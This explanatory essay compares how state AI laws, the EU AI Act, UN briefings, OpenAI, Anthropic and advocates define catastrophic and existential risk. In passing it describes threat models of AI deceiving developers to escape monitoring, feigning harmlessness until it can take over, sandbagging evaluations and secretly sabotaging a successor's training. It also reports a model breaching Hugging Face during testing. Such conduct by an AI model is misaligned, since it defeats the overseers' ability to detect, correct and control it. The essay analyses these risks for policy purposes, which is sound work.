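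The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in property damage. Under the law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

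The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures and the same three kinds of incident. It adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also has the same figures, and an earlier text of that bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists all three kinds of incident.

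These thresholds are tiny by the standards of 2008:

10,000,000 deaths ÷ 50 casualties = 200,000

$10 trillion ÷ $1 billion = 10,000

The states' threshold for a catastrophe is 200,000 times lower in people harmed, or 10,000 times lower in money, than a disaster that Bostrom and Ćirković clearly counted as global. It is also well below the 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage that they considered too small. The gap is wider still because the states also count serious injuries, so an event can legally be a catastrophe without killing anyone.

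The state laws use the phrase "catastrophic risk", without the word "global". *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations by Sundaram and Mani (2025), treats "catastrophic risk" as a separate and smaller category, and the laws fit that usage. People get confused when they shorten "global catastrophic risk" to "catastrophic risk" and then assume that a law using the shorter phrase is about the collapse of civilisation.

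### Why a legislator might want a low threshold

A court can count casualties and add up repair bills, but it can't easily decide whether a model has reduced humanity's potential. A low threshold also means a legislature doesn't have to settle whether AI could kill everyone, a question a RAND team found hard to answer. The duties tied to that threshold are modest. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, summarise the results when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits.

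Low thresholds can also produce warnings. All three states require companies to report "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control that injures even one person. An incident can also qualify without injuring anyone if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Companies have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. If reporting began at ten million deaths, officials would learn nothing from smaller failures, and there may be many of these. Axios pointed out in September 2026 that AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously, although that year's International AI Safety Report had judged existing systems incapable of making humanity lose control.

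None of these definitions names extinction, but an incident that killed everyone would meet their threshold of more than 50 deaths. California's legislators listed "loss of control" among the dangers in their findings, while New York's findings refer only to "catastrophic risks". Still, a company could satisfy the definition by studying a chemical attack that kills 60 people, without giving special attention to one that might kill everyone. The laws allow companies to set several tiers of danger but do not require it.

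The word "material" could make this worse, because somebody who takes it to mean "reasonably likely" might report a 50% chance of killing 60 people but not a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The expected deaths are 30 in the first case and eight million in the second.

Some existential risks also fall outside the definition. The harm has to come from a single incident, which excludes most of the gradual decline that Kasirzadeh describes and that Willis and colleagues included in their reading of the federal Act. A nonviolent shift to permanent tyranny would involve no casualties or property damage to count. All three states also exclude risks from lawful federal activity, which would apply if a national government brought about the tyranny lawfully.

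### If the definition decided which models to block

In the state laws, the definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what companies must publish and report. It would matter much more in a law that let the government block a model, for example if officials had to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk as the states define it.

The word "imminent" would then probably matter more than the number of casualties. If officials believed that a model had a 5% chance of escaping and killing everyone within several years, the possible death toll would be 160 million times the threshold, but they might well fail to convince a judge that the danger was imminent. They would have a much easier case against a model that was about to help someone release nerve gas in a railway station, even though far fewer people would die. One argument for such a limit is that officials could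 otherwise block any model on a hunch. But waiting until a danger is imminent is much riskier when nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

### International wording

Governments have avoided the word "extinction" in international agreements too. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not define "catastrophic", which presumably made the declaration easier to sign.

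The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" instead. It covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models if those risks could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and can include the loss of political freedom, which the American state laws largely omit, but it does not distinguish permanent losses from reversible ones. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

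The United Nations still uses the 2008 pair of terms. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN disaster risk office written with the International Science Council, defines an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". This is broader than the American Act's definition but narrower than Bostrom's, since a stable worldwide dictatorship need not involve any collapse. A global catastrophic risk could kill at least 10% of humanity or change its future course, but people could recover. Covid-19 killed between 6 and 20 million people, about 0.1% of humanity or slightly more. This is far below the UN threshold, though the higher estimates exceed the 2008 book's threshold of ten million deaths.

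Defining global catastrophes as recoverable also changes how the two terms are related. For Bostrom and Ćirković, every existential risk was also a global catastrophic risk, but under the UN briefing's wording no disaster can be both. Sundaram and Mani take both positions. Their introduction calls existential risks a subset of global catastrophic risks, but their working definition describes global catastrophes as less severe and recoverable.

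Stauffer and colleagues asked experts which of the 302 hazards on the UN's standard list could escalate into a global catastrophe. The experts' answers pointed to ten, including deadly pandemics, nuclear agents and armed conflict. AI was not on the list at the time, but their briefing added it separately, along with climate change, as a process that could create new hazards or make existing ones worse.

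## How AI companies, funders and campaigners choose their words

OpenAI and Anthropic have to follow the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, but each also has its own older safety policy, called the Preparedness Framework at OpenAI and the Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic. Both policies list dangerous abilities a model might have and the precautions each ability would require. OpenAI's definition of catastrophic risk used to explicitly include existential risk and no longer does, while Anthropic's has moved in the opposite direction.

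### OpenAI's change from "catastrophic risk" to "severe harm"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill "many individuals". A footnote specified that this "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". OpenAI graded models from low to critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It promised to stop developing any model that was still critical after safeguards.

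The critical grades described extreme dangers. A model would be critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling countries. It would be critical for autonomy if it could do AI research entirely by itself, because that might set off the kind of recursive self-improvement Yudkowsky had described.

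OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm", defined as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition doesn't mention existential risk. OpenAI called this a high bar, chosen so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It is fairly low by the standards Bostrom and Ćirković set in 2008. They considered 10,000 deaths too few to count as a global catastrophe, and a few thousand is fewer still, although hundreds of billions of dollars in damage falls within the range they left undecided.

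The two halves of OpenAI's threshold are also far apart. Dividing the money by the number of people shows how much damage each definition treats as equivalent to one victim:

2008 book: $10 trillion ÷ 10 million = $1 million

State laws: $1 billion ÷ 50 = $20 million

OpenAI, 2025: hundreds of billions ÷ thousands ≈ $100 million

A cyberattack that destroyed $50 billion of property without hurting anyone would therefore do 50 times the damage needed to reach the states' threshold, but OpenAI would not count it as severe harm.

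OpenAI also introduced five criteria for the dangers it would track. Each danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and moved it to other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political manipulation. This was a significant omission, because mass persuasion is one of the few ways AI could help bring about a permanent dictatorship without bloodshed. Defining the danger by deaths and economic damage seems to have affected what OpenAI measured.

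Although OpenAI took existential risk out of the definition, the framework still covers self-improvement, the process that Yudkowsky thought most likely to cause extinction. A model reaches the critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI warned that people might then struggle to keep control of the system. It said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards.

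In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with California and EU law. It uses roughly the same thresholds as the state laws. It also covers "harmful manipulation", which partly restores a subject that OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory, and thinks that monitoring after release will often be more useful than testing beforehand. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for dealing with the most serious risks.

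Three months later, OpenAI began rewriting that foundation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons: the forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

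OpenAI's definition of severe harm helps it choose which abilities to track, and those abilities then trigger the precautions, so the company did not have to estimate how many people Astra might kill. Changing the definition would have little effect on how OpenAI handled a model like Astra unless the company also changed the list of abilities. At the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety evidence it wanted to require before continuing major training runs.

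### Anthropic's use of "catastrophic"

Anthropic has used "catastrophic" since its first policy, published in September 2023, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. OpenAI adopted almost the same figures in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, uses "catastrophic risk" for much more serious harms. In a footnote, the term refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic adds that it does not follow any statutory definition and that it deals with California's thresholds separately.

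Anthropic has also changed its promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Whether or not that is right, the change matters more in practice than anything in the footnote.

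The policy is more precise about particular abilities. For newly invented biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic is concerned with events at least as bad as Covid-19. Officially confirmed deaths exceed 7 million, and estimates of the true toll are much higher, so this threshold is close to or above the 2008 book's upper anchor.

One test for AI research is whether progress has doubled in speed, with automation as a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year. At double the speed, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's comparable test requires five times the speed of 2024.

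A third threshold applies if an AI system that people trust with important work could plausibly carry out sabotage that led to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, an AI might secretly interfere with the training of its successor. Such sabotage might not kill anyone or cause financial losses at the time, so the threshold includes a danger that the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk would not cover until much later.

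The definitions now look like this:

| Source | Term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | Global catastrophic risk | Clearly includes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of loss |
| California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm to or death of many people, or hundreds of billions of dollars; includes existential risk |
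| OpenAI, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, 2026, for legal compliance | Systemic risk | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems and similar harms; no figures |

### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside other "societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, months before OpenAI or Anthropic published its policy. "Extinction" is a stronger word than the policies use, but the two are consistent, because a short public warning needs a danger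 that everybody can picture, while a company policy needs something that staff can test a model for.

Hendrycks, the Center's director, said at the time that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. That explains why the statement was short but not why it used "extinction". Three years earlier, Critch had given a good reason for preferring that word. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* reports that he wanted to reserve "existential risk" for extinction because people can agree on what extinction is much more easily than on which other futures would be equally bad. He suggested the term "societal-scale risks" for those other futures, and that phrase also appears in the 2023 statement. He still wanted people to work on them, without having to argue about whether they were worse than extinction.

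Convergence Analysis, a research group, also recommends saying "extinction" when one means extinction, and points out that loose wording can make a number hard to interpret. In one model of pandemics caused by research, the scientists Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that each pandemic had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that only one pandemic in ten thousand would create any danger of extinction. They presumably meant that one in ten thousand would cause extinction.

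"Extinction" excludes a permanent loss of control in which people survive. Some AI safety researchers think an AI takeover might leave many people alive, so they avoid stressing that everyone would die. The word also makes the statement easy for sceptics to dismiss. Vermeer's team at RAND found that killing every last human would be extremely hard, and someone could reject the statement on that basis while still expecting AI to kill a billion people. "Existential" would include the survivors' loss of control, but many readers would need the term explained first.

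### A funder's definition

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, chose the term "global catastrophic risks" for this part of its grantmaking. It also renamed a team after global catastrophic risks. The team had been set up to build the effective altruism community around longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the team's new name as part of a wider trend.

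The new name refers to the dangers and leaves out the philosophical reason for working on them, so people can support the work without first taking a view on future generations. The 2008 book's wider category had the same advantage. According to the post, the change could attract more resources, but work that matters for the long term without reducing a catastrophic risk may lose support, and the community may reason less well. The worry about reasoning makes sense if the community's members start presenting arguments that appeal to outsiders instead of the ones that persuaded the members themselves.

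Open Philanthropy has described global catastrophic risks as those that could destabilise the world enough to permanently worsen humanity's future or cause extinction. This is much closer to existential risk than the 2008 definition was. The Spanish flu and the Second World War would probably not qualify, because humanity recovered. But "permanently worsen" is less demanding than Bostrom's "permanent and drastic", so a lasting but moderate loss could meet Open Philanthropy's definition without being existential.

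A reader who knows the older definition of global catastrophic risk might assume that the funder's programme on such risks would give weight to any disaster that killed ten million people, but its stated concern is disasters with permanent effects.

### Does "catastrophe" hide the stakes?

People who worry about AI have argued online over whether to talk about avoiding catastrophe instead of existential risk. Supporters of talking about catastrophe say that most listeners find it more plausible, that they don't have to win an argument about extinction first, and that they avoid a term people constantly confuse with extinction. They concede that listeners may underestimate how bad the outcome could be.

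Opponents find the word "catastrophic" hopelessly vague because it could also describe a bank's loss of $500 million. All the definitions in the table exclude that loss, which is half the lowest threshold, the one used by the states. But most people have never read those definitions, so the objection is fair when applied to ordinary speech. Adding "global" would solve much of the problem, though people still disagree about whether Covid-19 was large enough to count.

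The earlier use of "AI safety" as a euphemism supports the opponents' case. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch recalled that people worried about extinction used to say "AI safety" because bad outcomes from AI were hard to discuss before about 2018. By 2020 the term was causing confusion. Critch had often heard people say that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety", although preventing crashes is clearly a safety issue. "Catastrophic" could cause similar confusion, as legislators already use it for incidents with 51 casualties.

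One side also argued that an AI that cannot cause a catastrophe probably can't cause an existential disaster either, so efforts to prevent catastrophes would cover the existential dangers too. The other side replied that a hostile AI might pretend to be harmless, avoiding smaller disasters until it was strong enough to take over.

Both points can be true, because the first is about what an AI can do and the second is about what it chooses to do. An AI able to overpower humanity could almost certainly kill ten million people, so a test for the lesser ability should detect it. But years without a disaster would not show that an AI was harmless, since it might be waiting. Such an AI could also deliberately do badly on the tests, which OpenAI's 2025 framework calls "sandbagging". If the company can't get a model to show its full ability, it plans to assume a cautious upper estimate.

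The first claim is weaker for bloodless takeovers. An AI might be very good at persuading governments to hand over power but unable to design a pathogen or cripple a power grid. Tests based on weapons and cyberattacks would not detect this danger, which is another reason to regret that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Some opponents also suspect that AIs that cause problems for a civilisation are a different kind of system from those that overthrow it, so precautions against one might not work against the other. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is a partial answer, because the company can look for secret interference without waiting for visible damage.

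### The charge against Anthropic

Some of the same critics accuse Anthropic of using "catastrophic" to obscure the danger. They say the company uses the word exclusively on its website and in its papers, never discusses extinction or disempowerment there, and mentions "existential" only a few times and indirectly.

The claim of exclusive use is no longer accurate, since Anthropic's 2026 policy puts existential threats first in its definition of "catastrophic". But the definition is in a footnote, and readers who skip it will find the word on almost every page with no indication of scale.

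Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more candid than critics suggest. Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that a model has harmful goals that affect its behaviour everywhere and that the company has failed to notice. But it says it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such a model. The term "catastrophic harm" is still ambiguous, because it could mean thousands of deaths or the end of human control.

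Amodei's own writing is similarly ambiguous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks that whether "we lose control of a model" depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. Losing control of one model could be a brief accident or a permanent disaster. So Anthropic discusses the mechanism behind many existential scenarios, but readers often have to work out for themselves how bad the result might be.

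Samin alleges in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that when Anthropic's representatives talk privately to officials about existential risk, they sound little different from OpenAI's lobbyists, even though they talk about alignment in public. Samin tells readers to ask the officials themselves. Published documents can't settle the allegation. It is more serious than a complaint about vocabulary, because officials who hear only about cyberattacks may write laws that address nothing else.

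### Experiments on public reactions

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and other present harms fear that talk of existential risk draws attention away from those harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, after registering their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

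The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms. In all conditions, people worried much more about the immediate harms. This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that every worry about extinction replaces a worry about bias. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a few headlines in a survey are very different from years of news coverage. Legislators also have limited time and money, so they might neglect one problem for another even if voters care about both.

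The experiment cannot show whether campaigners should say "existential" or "catastrophic", because it did not compare the two terms. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines and treated the catastrophic ones as a test of existential warnings. No published experiment seems to have compared the terms for AI by giving people the same scenario under different names. Such a study could ask participants how many deaths they imagined, whether they expected humanity to recover, and which policies they would support. Until then, the claims that "catastrophe" sounds more plausible and that it makes people underestimate the danger are both reasonable guesses.
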